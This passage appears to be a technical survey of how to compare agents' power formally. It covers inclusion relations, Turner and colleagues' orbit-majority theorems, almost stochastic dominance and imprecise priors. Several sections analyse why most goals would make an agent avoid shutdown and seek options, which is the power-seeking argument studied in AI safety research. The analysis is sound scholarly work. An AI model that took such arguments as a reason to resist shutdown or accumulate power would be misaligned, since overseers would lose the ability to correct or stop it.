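Researchers have long suspected that agents with very different goals would want to survive and to learn. Tarsney uses the two propositions to explain why. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever the world does without it. If the agent could have produced the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, its menu if it survives contains its menu if it is destroyed, usually in the interior sense.

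Free information works in a similar way. Suppose a coin toss has decided which of two boxes contains outcome 1 and which contains outcome 2. An uninformed agent gets each outcome with probability 1/2, whichever box it opens. If it can look first, it can get either outcome for certain or any mixture of the two, including the original half-and-half if it ignores what it saw. This is closely related to the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility.

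Both explanations work only if the agent can reproduce its old lotteries exactly, and Gallow describes cases in which it can't. In one, an agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death and the same choice again if it survives. Only the safe option guarantees survival, and only roulette leads to later rounds, so inclusion doesn't rank them. Gallow calculates that an agent with randomly drawn desires is more likely to start with roulette.

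In another case, an agent pays to avoid information. A reliable predictor has given the agent 100 paperclips if it expects the agent to hand one over later. The agent can first pay 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction. Gallow's agent evaluates an act by the news that performing it would bring, and it foresees its own later choices. If the agent heard the prediction, it would see no point in handing over a paperclip, so the predictor would have expected this and given it nothing. If the agent stays ignorant, it will hand one over and end up with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9, so it pays the 90. Tarsney's trees exclude this case because their chance events have fixed probabilities that don't depend on what the agent will do.

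### Is the result trivial?

A menu that includes every option on another menu can't be worse, which may look too obvious to be worth proving. Gallow points out that if power means an ability to pursue one's ends without cost, power is useful by definition. Cost-free birthday candles are useful by definition too, but people don't conclude from this that superintelligent machines will collect them.

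Tarsney notes that Gallow's definition refers to the agent's own ends, whereas inclusion and interiority compare menus without reference to a goal. He accepts that the propositions are elementary, but replies that they have consequences for what an agent will risk. Suppose an agent can either keep the untouched draw or take a gamble that gives its worst outcome with probability p and strike-out otherwise. The gamble is worth (1 − p)(1 + m)/2 and the draw (1 + m)/3, so the agent gambles whenever p is below 1/3, whatever the value of m. Inclusion alone doesn't guarantee this. If boost with one slip replaces the draw as the alternative to the gamble, an agent with m = 1 would accept a risk of up to 1/4 to have strike-out, but an agent with m = 0 would accept none.

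Tarsney's other reply is that the two relations give a single explanation for survival, information and, more tentatively, resources. Together, the two replies answer the charge of emptiness fairly well, but they do less to show what agents will actually pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many ends, but not enough to justify the time spent trying to get it. Thorstad separates what would help realise a goal from what an agent will pursue, and observes that he doesn't rob banks even though money is useful to him, because he also cares about other people and the law.

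A defender can include all such drawbacks in the outcomes. But then the larger menu seldom contains the smaller one, since lotteries that include a robbery differ from those that don't. Gallow argues that even extra options can have drawbacks, because they take time to consider and may cause resentment. Tarsney agrees that real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others, and defends the relations as idealisations, like results about infinitely repeated games. The relations come closest to applying when an agent has a chance of almost complete control, since a menu with every lottery on it contains every other menu.

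Gallow goes further and argues that descriptions of real-world outcomes should include the act that produced them, because an agent may care about that too. Then two different acts never lead to the same outcome, so no menu contains another, and requiring every goal to agree ranks none of them. Even so, some predictions are still possible. Suppose an agent can take prize a today or wait and choose among b, c, d and e. Neither menu contains the other, but if each prize is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, it waits with probability 4/5. Relabelling the prizes would fit the first menu inside the second.

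## Position three: rank when most permutations of every goal agree

Suppose an agent can take prize a today or wait and choose one of b, c, d and e, and its goal gives the five prizes five different values. There are 120 ways to assign those values to the prizes. In 24 of them a gets the highest value, and in the other 96 the agent does better by waiting. These counts are the same whatever the five values are.

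Orbit majority turns this kind of count into a general rule. It needs no prior over goals, although it counts every permuted version of a goal equally.

### Orbits and votes

A permutation φ of the states turns a reward function R into another, φ·R, which gives state φ(s) the reward that R gives state s. The orbit of R is the set of all reward functions that permutations can produce from it. A reward function that gives five states five different rewards has an orbit of 5! = 120 members. One that gives 1 to one state and 0 to the other four has an orbit of only five, because exchanging two zeros leaves the function unchanged.

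Goal priors have orbits too. Permuting a prior means permuting every reward function in it while keeping the probabilities the same. If a prior puts all its probability on "1 for being shut down, 0 otherwise", its orbit has one member for each state in the environment. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, relabelling the states doesn't change the prior, so its orbit has only one member.

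Now take two quantities that depend on the prior, f₁ and f₂, such as the POWER of two states. Turner and colleagues write that f₁ is at least f₂ for "most" priors if, in every orbit,

number of members with f₁ > f₂ ≥ number of members with f₁ < f₂

They compare this to a vote among the members of each orbit, in which members with f₁ = f₂ abstain. The first state can tie the vote in some or all orbits, but the claim fails if it loses in even one. If each state loses in at least one orbit, the two are unranked. Cycles are also possible, because each comparison involves only two states and different members may agree on different comparisons.

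The definition covers priors that put all their probability on one reward function, so it applies to single goals as well as to beliefs about goals. A permutation-invariant prior is the only member of its orbit, so the comparison over that orbit depends on it alone. The first state must therefore have at least as much POWER as the second under every such prior.

### Six versions of one goal

The smallest useful example is a moment from the video game Pac-Man, which *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) reduces to three final outcomes. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him immediately. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. The goal can be any assignment of utilities to these three outcomes, regardless of the game's usual score.

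Suppose the utilities are 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign them:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | right |

Four of the six favour staying alive. Any other three different numbers would give the same count, since only their order matters here.

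Goals with ties have smaller orbits, but going right is still better in at least as many versions as going left. With utilities 10, 0 and 0, going right is better in two of the three versions and going left is better in one. With 10, 10 and 0, going right is better in the version where death gets 0, and the two choices tie in the other two versions. If all three utilities are equal, there is only one version, and the choices tie. So going right ranks above going left by orbit majority, even though neither menu contains the other.

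### Why the larger menu can't lose

Checking every orbit by hand is impossible in a larger environment. Turner and colleagues avoid it with a pairing argument.

Let A and B be finite menus. B contains a copy of A if some involution φ maps every option in A to an option in B. Let V_A(u) and V_B(u) be the optimal values of A and B under goal u.

Relabelling the options and the goal together changes no expected utility, because each probability still multiplies the same number as before. The copy of A is therefore worth exactly as much under φ·u as A is under u. Since B contains that copy, and perhaps more,

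V_B(φ·u) ≥ V_A(u)

This holds for every goal, so it also holds with φ·u in place of u. An involution undoes itself, so permuting φ·u once more gives back u, and the inequality becomes

V_B(u) ≥ V_A(φ·u)

Now suppose that u favours A, which means that V_A(u) > V_B(u). Putting the three inequalities together gives

V_B(φ·u) ≥ V_A(u) > V_B(u) ≥ V_A(φ·u)

so φ·u favours B. It belongs to the same orbit as u. Two different goals also can't turn into the same goal under φ, because applying φ again recovers each of them. Every member of the orbit that favours A therefore has its own partner that favours B, and B can't lose the vote.

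In the Pac-Man example, φ can swap death and cherry, which pairs the first row of the table with the third and the second with the fourth. The last two rows favour going right, and neither is paired with another row.

The proof also works for priors, with average optimal value in place of optimal value. It doesn't work for permutations that aren't involutions, as a pair of one-lottery menus shows. One menu gives three outcomes the probabilities 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the other gives them 0, 2/3 and 1/3. Moving every label one place along turns the first menu into the second, and moving them one place back turns the second into the first. If any permutation were good enough, neither menu could lose a vote to the other. But of the three goals that value a single outcome, two favour the second menu. (The three goals that value two outcomes equally and the remaining one at nothing split two to one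 for the first menu, so orbit majority leaves this pair unranked.)

### From menus to states and actions

Turner and colleagues' theorems apply the pairing argument to Markov decision processes. The theorems differ in what must contain a copy of what, and in whether they rank POWER or the chance of being optimal.

Proposition 6.6 ranks states by POWER. The comparison only needs to cover lists of discounted visits that are the unique best for some reward function at some discount rate. Suppose the lists available from state s include a copy of every such list available from state s′. Then s has at least as much POWER as s′ by orbit majority, at every discount rate γ. If s also has a list outside the copy that is the unique best for some reward function, the ranking is strict whenever 0 < γ < 1.

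The open state and the return state satisfy this condition. From either one, the agent can stay where it is or keep moving back and forth to a neighbouring state. The involution swaps the two states with each other and does the same with their neighbours. Only the open state also lets the agent remain at the neighbour, which is the best plan whenever the neighbour has the higher reward, so the open state has strictly more POWER by orbit majority. Some priors still give the return state more POWER. If the return state and its neighbour have a reward of 1 and every other state has 0, POWER is 1 at the return state and 0 at the open state, and exchanging the labels reverses these values.

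Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, that are available in the same state. Suppose the visit lists that begin with a contain a copy of those that begin with a′. If the agent also can't return to the starting state after a′, then a leads to at least as much expected POWER. If instead a and a′ (or actions with identical effects) are the only ways from the starting state into the parts of the environment that they lead to, then a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′. Both conclusions are orbit majorities. Turner and colleagues use the proposition to argue that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it removes options and adds none.

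Few environments have copies that match at every step. Theorem 6.13 requires less because it covers only agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. For these agents, only the final pattern of behaviour matters, which is the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. Suppose one set of patterns contains a copy of another set, and the patterns in these two sets share no state with any other pattern that could be uniquely best. Then, by orbit majority, the larger set is at least as likely as the smaller one to contain a pattern with the highest average reward.

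The most discussed application is shutdown. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in the shutdown state or in at least two other states. By a corollary of the theorem, settling somewhere other than shutdown is strictly more likely to be optimal in the majority sense. The agent cannot leave shutdown, so it has to avoid it altogether to settle elsewhere. The corollary implies much less about states the agent can leave, because it can pass through them without settling there, just as a robot that tends not to stay in the exact centre of a room may still walk across it.

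### When more POWER lies on a detour

Theorem 6.13 concerns where an agent ends up, so it doesn't determine which way the agent goes first. In Turner and colleagues' detour environment, the agent can reach every place from one state that it can reach from the other, plus one more. At γ = 1, the state with the extra option therefore has at least as much POWER under every prior, which is more than orbit majority requires.

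Going to that state still ranks lower by probability of being optimal, because that probability is only 1/3 under uniform draws. Every permutation leaves the prior unchanged, so this one probability determines the ranking.

Rankings by POWER and by the chance of being optimal agree at a fork where two actions lead to entirely separate sets of final patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues expect such forks to be reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

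### How large the majority is

Orbit majority holds even when the permutations split evenly. Turner and colleagues asked whether having more permutations would guarantee a larger margin, and Turner and Tadepalli proved that it does.

Suppose that B contains n copies of A, and that n involutions each exchange A with one of the copies while leaving the other copies unchanged. Every goal that favours A then has n partners that favour B, one for each involution. If no two of these partners are the same, the goals that favour B in every orbit outnumber those that favour A by at least n to 1, so B is at least as good as A for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the orbit.

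Pac-Man has n = 2, because one involution swaps death with the cherry and the other swaps death with the apple. Each of the two goals that favour death has one partner with the cherry on top and one with the apple on top. That makes four different partners, which are the four rows that favour going right.

Orders that lead to death must not share partners, as Turner and Tadepalli show with an artificial decision rule. The rule takes the numbers 1, 2 and 3, assigned to the three outcomes in some order, and chooses death for three of the six orders. No two of these three orders differ by a single exchange, so exchanging death with either fruit always gives an order for which the rule chooses a fruit. Each order that leads to death therefore has two partners. But the rule chooses a fruit for only three orders, so each of those is a partner twice, and the rule chooses fruit no more often than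 death.

In the environment with the shutdown, return and open states, the agent can settle permanently in any of those three or in the open state's neighbour. Shutdown can be exchanged with each of the other three, so n = 3. Avoiding shutdown therefore achieves the highest average reward for at least three quarters of the versions of every reward function, whereas the original theorem guaranteed only half. The full game of Pac-Man has far more places to end up, and Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million favours dying at once.

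The bound counts only complete copies, so it can be too low. If an agent could settle in two places by going left and in three others by going right, the set of three contains only one full copy of the set of two, so the theorem guarantees only that going right is best in at least half of the versions. When all five rewards are different, going right is best in three fifths of them. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that a fractional version of their theorem covers such cases.

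### Agents that don't choose the best option

The pairing argument does not require the agent to choose optimally, only that a change of goal redirects its choices. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable from A to B if some permutation turns every parameter setting that makes it favour A into one that makes it favour B. The parameter may be a utility function, a reward function used in training, or anything else that can be permuted. If n permutations do this and always lead to different settings, the majority for B is again at least n to 1.

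Turner and Tadepalli prove that many procedures are retargetable in this way, including all those that depend only on the options' expected utilities. The Pac-Man example, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0, illustrates how many permutations favor each option.

| How the agent chooses an outcome | Versions in which fruit is likelier | Versions in which death is likelier | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| the highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
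| the lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Boltzmann choice, temperature 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| at random among all outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Under Boltzmann choice, the probability of an outcome is proportional to e raised to its utility divided by a "temperature", so better outcomes are more likely but none is certain. Above a temperature of about 10.4, even an agent that values death most is more likely to end up with one of the two fruits, so all six versions favour fruit. The fourth row describes a satisficer, which accepts anything above a threshold. According to Turner and Tadepalli's caption, two thirds of the versions favour fruit here too, but in their figures two versions strictly favour fruit and four are tied. That still satisfies the 2-to-1 requirement, since no version favours death.

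An agent that picks its lowest-utility outcome also stays alive in four of the six versions, so the table is limited as a measure of power. The counts show which outcomes tend to occur, and a larger set contains more of the possible outcomes whatever rule the agent uses to choose. But standard POWER measures how well an agent could do. Retargetability is therefore better suited to predicting behaviour than to measuring an ability to achieve goals.

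Some procedures aren't retargetable at all. A trivial example is a procedure that always chooses death. Turner and Tadepalli give a more interesting example from *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms and collects items such as keys and swords. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never picked up the key needed to leave the first room. It therefore never found the sword in another room, so changing the reward for that sword couldn't affect what it learned. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable learning algorithms will be more retargetable, since they can find more of the outcomes that might be rewarded.

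### What gets permuted

In the same game, the size of the majority depends on the class of goals. Suppose a goal can give any value to any screen the player might see after 1,000 steps. Far more screens require leaving the first room than staying in it, and n is the ratio of these two counts, rounded down. Now suppose a goal can only give a positive weight to each of the four kinds of item. The first room contains a key and none of the others, so exchanging the key's weight with each of the other three gives n = 3. Leaving the room has the majority in both cases, but the guaranteed share falls from nearly all versions of a goal to three quarters.

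A different choice can even reverse the ranking. The player has five actions at the start, and Turner and Tadepalli consider a variant in which it will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the goal rewards only the first action, at least four times as many versions of the goal favour one of the four fatal actions as favour climbing down. If the goal rewards the states that follow, most versions favour climbing down, because staying alive leads to more states. Anyone who uses orbit majority to compare two situations therefore has to decide first whether goals concern actions, states or something else, which the agent's environment doesn't determine.

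### Reward functions and goals

Turner later argued that it is a mistake to treat the reward function used in training as the trained agent's goal. Turner and Tadepalli accept this in a footnote, calling their own use of "reward function" somewhat loose. Rewards determine how the training algorithm adjusts the agent's neural network, and so influence how the agent will behave in new situations, but they don't ensure that it will try to obtain reward there. An agent rewarded for reaching a cherry may learn to head for red objects, or to turn right.

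This caveat weakens predictions about trained agents more than it weakens comparisons of power. A prediction that most reward functions would produce an agent that avoids shutdown depends on how the reward function affects what the agent learns. Training must be retargetable, meaning that permuting the rewards redirects the trained agent's behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli expect this to hold for advanced systems because different rewards will instil different internal goals, but they call the idea speculation. Comparing two situations by orbit majority doesn't depend on training, because it counts the goals an agent might have, however it came to have them.

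### How strike-out and boost divide the orbits

Orbit majority ranks many pairs that unanimous dominance leaves unranked, but strike-out and boost are not one of those pairs. Both menus are symmetric in the three outcomes, so permuting a goal changes neither menu's optimal value. The comparison between the menus therefore comes out the same for every goal in an orbit.

| Utilities, in any order | Members of the orbit | Strike-out | Boost | Vote |
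|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 6 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6 to 0 for strike-out |
| 10, 2, 0 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 6 to 0 for boost |
| 10, 10, 0 | 3 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 3 to 0 for strike-out |
| 10, 0, 0 | 3 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 3 to 0 for boost |

Strike-out does better under most permutations in some orbits, and boost does better in others, so the pair is unranked. POWER also ranks them differently depending on the prior. Independent uniform draws and the fourth powers of such draws are both permutation-invariant, but POWER is higher for strike-out under one and for boost under the other. Changing boost to allow a thousand extra slips would still leave the pair unranked, since strike-out would still do better under all three permutations of 10, 10 and 0.

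The same holds for any two menus that look the same after every relabelling. For these menus, any majority of an orbit is the whole orbit, so orbit majority ranks them only if every goal agrees.

The relation is more useful when one menu is larger than the other. Suppose that two agents must each remove one slip. The first may remove only the slip for outcome 3, while the second may remove the slip for either outcome 1 or outcome 2. Neither menu contains the other, and an agent that dislikes outcome 3 most is better off with the first menu. But swapping outcomes 1 and 3 turns the only lottery on the first menu into one of the lotteries on the second. When the three utilities are all different, the second menu is better for four of the goal's six permutations.

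### A one per cent chance of a crash

Copies have to match exactly, which seldom happens in real environments. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events can make their conditions hard to satisfy, and they leave "almost similar" sets to future work.

A small change to the Pac-Man example shows how fragile the ranking can be. Going left still means certain death, but going right now has a fourth possible outcome, a 1 per cent chance that the game crashes before Pac-Man reaches the fruit. No relabelling turns a certain death into a lottery with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, so neither menu contains a copy of the other. Containing a copy is sufficient for a higher ranking but not necessary, so orbit majority might still have ranked going right higher.

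The ranking no longer holds with the 1 per cent chance of a crash. For example, the utilities 1, 1, 0.995 and 0 have 12 versions. If crashes are impossible, 6 versions favour going right, 2 favour going left and 4 are indifferent. With the chance of a crash, 5 favour going right and 7 favour going left. The ranking requires a majority in every orbit, so losing this one leaves the pair unranked. Going right lowers expected utility by at most 0.01 for those 7 versions and raises it by at least 0.99 for 3 of the other 5, but orbit majority only counts versions and ignores the size of these differences.

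## Position four: allow a small, measured amount of disagreement

In the crash example, 7 of the 12 versions of Pac-Man's goal favour going left. If he goes right, those 7 lose a total of only 0.035, while the other 5 gain a total of 3.01. A relation that measured these losses and gains could rank going right higher and still record how much disagreement it overrode.

In 2002, Moshe Leshno and Haim Levy proposed a relation of this kind for comparing investments. It applies to lotteries over money, so it needs some adapting to compare power.

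### Agreement among investors

Suppose an investor has to choose between two uncertain payoffs, X and Y. Let F(x) be the probability that X pays x or less, and G(x) the same probability for Y. X has first-order stochastic dominance over Y if F(x) is never above G(x) and is somewhere below it, so that X is at least as likely as Y to pay more than any given sum. This guarantees that everyone who prefers more money to less expects at least as much utility from X, because

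expected utility of X − expected utility of Y = the integral of u′(x) × [G(x) − F(x)]

where u′(x) is marginal utility, the rate at which utility rises with money at x. If neither factor is ever negative, X can't do worse. If F is above G over some range, an investor whose utility rises only within that range prefers Y.

Second-order stochastic dominance requires agreement only among risk-averse investors, whose marginal utility never rises as the payoff grows. For them, a gap between the curves at low payoffs counts at least as much as an equal gap at high payoffs. X may therefore fall behind at high payoffs if its lead at lower ones makes up for it. X dominates if the running total of the area between G and F, starting from the lowest payoff, never becomes negative.

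*Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers* (Leshno and Levy, 2002) gives an example in which one unusual investor blocks both rankings. X pays a million dollars with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise, while Y pays one dollar for certain. An investor who values only the first dollar gets an expected utility of 0.99 from X and 1 from Y, and so prefers Y. This investor counts as risk-averse, so X doesn't dominate Y by either test. Leshno and Levy doubt that any real investor would choose Y.

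### The violation ratio

Almost stochastic dominance, their solution, allows F to rise above G as long as it does so only a little:

violation ratio = the area where F is above G ÷ the total area between the two curves

X almost-dominates Y at a threshold ε, where ε is below 1/2, if the violation ratio is at most ε. In the million-dollar example, the violation has an area of 0.01 and the total area is about 990,000, so the ratio is about 1 in 99 million.

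X almost-dominates Y at ε if and only if X is at least as good as Y for every investor whose marginal utility varies by at most a factor of 1/ε − 1. Among investors whose marginal utility varies by at most a factor of K, the one least favourable to X has a marginal utility of K where F is above G and 1 everywhere else. This investor does at least as well with X as long as K times the violation is no larger than the remaining area. When the violation ratio is exactly ε, the remaining area is 1/ε − 1 times the violation, so K can be at most 1/ε − 1.

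A threshold of 0.05, for example, covers all investors whose marginal utility varies by up to a factor of 19. An investor would prefer the certain dollar to the gamble on a million only if they valued some dollars about 99 million times as much as others.

Lowering ε to 0 gives first-order dominance. As ε approaches 1/2, the factor approaches 1, leaving only investors who value every dollar equally and therefore rank payoffs by their average. Raising ε thus moves the relation from requiring unanimity towards comparing a single average.

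Leshno and Levy say that the choice of threshold is subjective. They suggest informing it with an experiment in which researchers raise X's highest prize until, say, 95 per cent of participants choose X, and then calculate the ratio.

Leshno and Levy's main application shows how contentious the choice can be. Stocks return 12 per cent in a year with probability 0.9 and 5 per cent otherwise, while bonds return 9 per cent with probability 0.6 and 7 per cent otherwise. The violation ratio for stocks over bonds is about 0.057 after one year and shrinks over longer periods. They conclude that most long-term investors should prefer more stocks, as financial advisers often say. But under constant relative risk aversion, a standard assumption in economics, someone who prefers the bonds for one year will also prefer them for fifty. They call such a preference extreme in this example, but concede that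 others might find it reasonable.

Their theorem for risk-averse investors also contained an error. Tzeng, Huang and Shih (2013), in *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance*, compare an option that pays 2 with probability 3/4 and 5 otherwise with one that pays 1 with probability 1/4 and 3 otherwise. The original definition ranks the first option higher at a ratio of 1/5, but they construct a utility function in the permitted class that gives the second a higher expected utility. They correct the definition by measuring violations in the running totals of the area and requiring the higher-ranked option to have at least as high an average. They confirm the first-order theorem, which is the one a comparison of power needs.

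### Estimating the ratio

In practice, the curves usually have to come from a sample. Baíllo, Cárcamo and Mora-Corral (2024), in *Tests for almost stochastic dominance*, estimate the smallest threshold at which X almost-dominates Y as

½ × [1 − (average of X − average of Y) ÷ total area between the curves]

Resampling the data many times then shows how uncertain the estimate is. No sample can prove exact dominance, because some distributions that violate it are too close to tell apart from ones that satisfy it. Almost-dominance allows small violations, so a test can produce positive evidence for it.

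Among full-time Spanish workers in their twenties, for example, the curves for men's and women's hourly wages cross twice. In a sample of about 15,000 workers, the estimated violation ratio for men's wages over women's is only about 0.0007, but the 95 per cent upper bound is 0.047. In simulations, Baíllo and colleagues needed larger samples when the curves crossed where there were few observations. The estimate is also unreliable when the two distributions are almost identical, because it divides one tiny area by another.

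Song and Sun (2025), in *Almost Dominance*, calculate confidence intervals for similar ratios and apply them to inequality in the United Kingdom. They use the ratios to compare whole families of inequality indices, which differ in how much weight they give each part of the income distribution. The same factor, 1/ε − 1, limits how much those weights can vary.

Some comparisons involve several attributes. Light (2026), in *Tractable Relaxations of Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and CVaR*, starts from a theorem that exact dominance holds when the possible results of two options can be paired so that the better option is never behind on any attribute. Light relaxes this condition by allowing shortfalls whose weighted total is at most a fraction γ of the weighted total of gains. (With one attribute, ε = γ/(1 + γ), because γ divides losses by gains and ε divides losses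 by the sum of losses and gains.) A single optimisation finds the best pairing and the smallest γ that works.

Light tested the method on about 11,700 orders from a Brazilian online marketplace, using eight measures of delivery and customer satisfaction. Sellers with a better delivery record did better on average, but exact dominance failed because slightly more of their parcels spent a long time with the carrier. Allowing losses of 0.036 per cent of the gains was enough to restore the ranking. Light also gives error bounds for finite samples that don't grow explicitly with the number of attributes. These bounds could help compare what several people can attain at the same time.

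### Ranking language models

In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) use almost-dominance to compare AI systems. In one experiment, they took twelve language models' answers to 5,000 instructions and combined eight automatic scores for each answer into one number. This gave each model a distribution of scores, and they could compare these distributions in the same way as distributions of payoffs.

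They tried thresholds of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4, but found it hard to choose one that would rank all the models consistently. Their alternative needs no threshold. It averages each model's violation ratios against all the others and produces a complete ranking, with the lowest average first.

The results show why the size of a failure matters. The model Flan-T5 ranked sixth by average win rate, a common benchmark measure that counts how often one model beats another, but close to last by the dominance methods, which also take into account how bad its worst answers were. Orbit majority shares the win rate's weakness of ignoring how large a failure is.

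### From money to power

No published work seems to have applied stochastic dominance to power, so the following is a proposal. Outcomes in a decision tree have no natural order, so there is no marginal utility to limit. But each goal has an optimal value in each situation, and if every goal's values range from 0 to 1, these optimal values can take the place of money. Drawing a goal from a prior then gives a distribution of attained value for each situation. This proposal keeps the whole distribution, whereas Turner and colleagues use only an average.

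Here the investor's role is played by an evaluator, the person measuring power, who has to decide how much different improvements count. One evaluator might care more about raising an agent from 0.5 to 0.6 than from 0.9 to 1, while another might care equally about both.

Suppose that m, the value of the middle outcome, is uniform between 0 and 1. Strike-out's value, (1 + m)/2, is then uniform between 0.5 and 1, and boost's, (3 + m)/5, is uniform between 0.6 and 0.8. The goals that do better with boost, those with m below 1/3, make up one third of the total. Averaged over all goals, their losses from having strike-out instead come to

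the integral from 0 to 1/3 of (1 − 3m)/10 = 1/60

The other goals' gains total 4/60. The violation ratio is therefore 1/5, and strike-out is at least as good for every evaluator whose marginal value varies by at most a factor of 4. An evaluator who cares only whether the agent can reach 0.6 would still prefer boost, which reaches it for every goal, whereas strike-out reaches it for only 80 per cent.

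If boost allows k extra slips, the ratio of losses to gains is 4 to (k − 1)².

| Slips added | Ranked higher | Goals that disagree | Violation ratio | Marginal value may vary by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | strike-out | none | 0 | any factor |
| 2 | strike-out | 33% | 0.2 | 4 |
| 3 | neither | 50% each way | 0.5 | no variation (a tie) |
| 10 | boost | 18% | 0.047 | about 20 |
| 1,000 | boost | 0.2% | 0.000004 | about 250,000 |

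Unanimous dominance and orbit majority both leave the last four rows unranked. With a threshold of 0.05, almost-dominance still leaves the original pair unranked, but it ranks boost higher once the agent can add at least ten slips. For any fixed threshold, the relation is also transitive, because it requires agreement among a fixed class of evaluators.

The method of Nitsure and colleagues would be less suitable here. They square the differences before adding them, which lowers strike-out's violation ratio to 1/9 but removes the link with a factor of 4. Their average against all rivals also depends on which rivals are present. Adding eight very slightly weaker copies of boost would reverse the order of boost and strike-out, giving boost an average ratio of about 0.10 and strike-out about 0.11.

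### The ratio still needs a prior

In finance, the probabilities in the ratio describe payoffs, but here they describe goals. If m is the square of a uniform draw, the violation ratio for strike-out and boost is exactly 1/2, so no permitted threshold ranks them. If m is the cube of a uniform draw, boost ranks higher, with a ratio of about 0.34. Almost-dominance therefore still requires choosing a prior, but it shows how close that prior comes to full agreement.

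The dissenting goals can be ordinary even when the violation ratio is small. With a thousand slips, only goals with m above about 0.998 favour strike-out. These are rare under a uniform prior, but they include every goal of the form "get either of these two outcomes".

Excluding specific goals, such as all those with m below 1/3, requires no probabilities. Hu and Stepanyan (2018), in *Reference-Based Almost Stochastic Dominance Rules with Application in Risk-Averse Optimization*, offer a more systematic way to do this for investors. They start from one investor's approximate utility function and require agreement only among functions within a chosen distance of it. A similar rule for power could start from a goal with m = 1/2 and include every goal whose m is within 1/6 of that. Strike-out is at least as good for all of these goals, however likely each one is. But, as with any restriction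 on the class of goals, someone has to justify the starting point and the distance.

### Losing track of the goals

Comparing distributions of attained value also discards information about which goals each situation serves. Suppose an agent is equally likely to want to make music or to bake bread. The piano room and the oven room each let it attain its goal half the time, so their distributions are identical and the method ranks them equal. Unanimous dominance leaves the rooms unranked, which describes them better.

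The problem can be worse than a false tie. Consider three equally likely goals that an agent can attain with these probabilities:

| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation A | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Situation B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Sorted from smallest to largest, A's values are 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, and B's are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. A therefore first-order dominates B with a violation ratio of zero, even though B has the higher value for two of the three goals.

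The remedy is to compare each goal with itself. Moving from B to A lowers the value for the first two goals by 0.4 in total and raises it for the third by 0.7, so the losses are 4/11, or about 0.36, of the losses and gains added together. For strike-out and boost the ratio remains 1/5, because both values rise with m and so the two ways of pairing them coincide. In the Pac-Man example with the crash, the ratio for going right is about 1 in 30,000 when comparing the distributions, but 1.1 per cent when comparing each of the 12 versions with itself.

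With this change, the factor of 4 limits how unevenly one may weight the goals. Strike-out's average is at least as high as boost's even if some goals count up to four times as much as others. Light's second relaxation similarly sets a minimum and maximum weight for each test that makes up a dominance relation. The ranking of strike-out and boost holds under any prior that gives every value of m between half and twice its density under the uniform prior, which amounts to requiring agreement across a set of priors.

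## Position five: keep a set of priors and report an interval

Someone measuring power may know too little about an agent's goals to choose one prior, but enough to reject many priors. For example, they may be confident that agents rate the middle outcome, on average, roughly halfway between the worst and the best, but have no reason to prefer a mean of 0.5 to one of 0.45. The fifth position keeps every prior they aren't prepared to reject. Each situation's score is then an interval from its lowest to its highest average optimal value under those priors.

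The mathematics comes from imprecise probability, which statisticians and philosophers developed to represent partial ignorance. No published measure of power seems to use it in this way, so this position, like the use of almost-dominance for power, is a proposal.

### Sets of probabilities

Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, imagines a person who makes three judgements about a football match. The home team has at most an even chance of winning, a win is at least as likely as a draw, and a draw is at least as likely as a loss. Many probability distributions fit these judgements. Walley keeps all of them, as what is called a credal set.

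The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. In this example, a win has a probability between 1/3 and 1/2, a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and a loss between 0 and 1/3. Similarly, the lower and upper expectations of a quantity are the smallest and largest averages that distributions in the set give it. An interval score uses a set of distributions over goals instead of match results, and it consists of the lower and upper expectations of optimal value.

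Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, distinguishes two reasons to use a set. A person may be committed to one probability but unable to work out what it is, which Levi calls imprecision. Or they may see no good reason to single out one probability, which he calls indeterminacy. Both can arise when comparing power. In an existing population, each goal has some actual frequency, and a survey could narrow the set. For an agent that nobody has built, there may be no correct prior to discover. The calculations are the same in both cases, but more data would fill a gap in the ranking only in the first case.

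### Finding the ends of the interval

Once we know the optimal value of a situation under each goal, its average under a prior is

the sum over goals u of p(u) × optimal value under u

The prior p only supplies the weights in the average, so the average is linear in p. For a mixture of 30 per cent p₁ and 70 per cent p₂, the average is 0.3 times the average under p₁ plus 0.7 times the average under p₂. A mixture's average therefore always lies between the lowest and highest averages of its components. POWER is also linear in p, because it subtracts the current reward and rescales separately for each goal.

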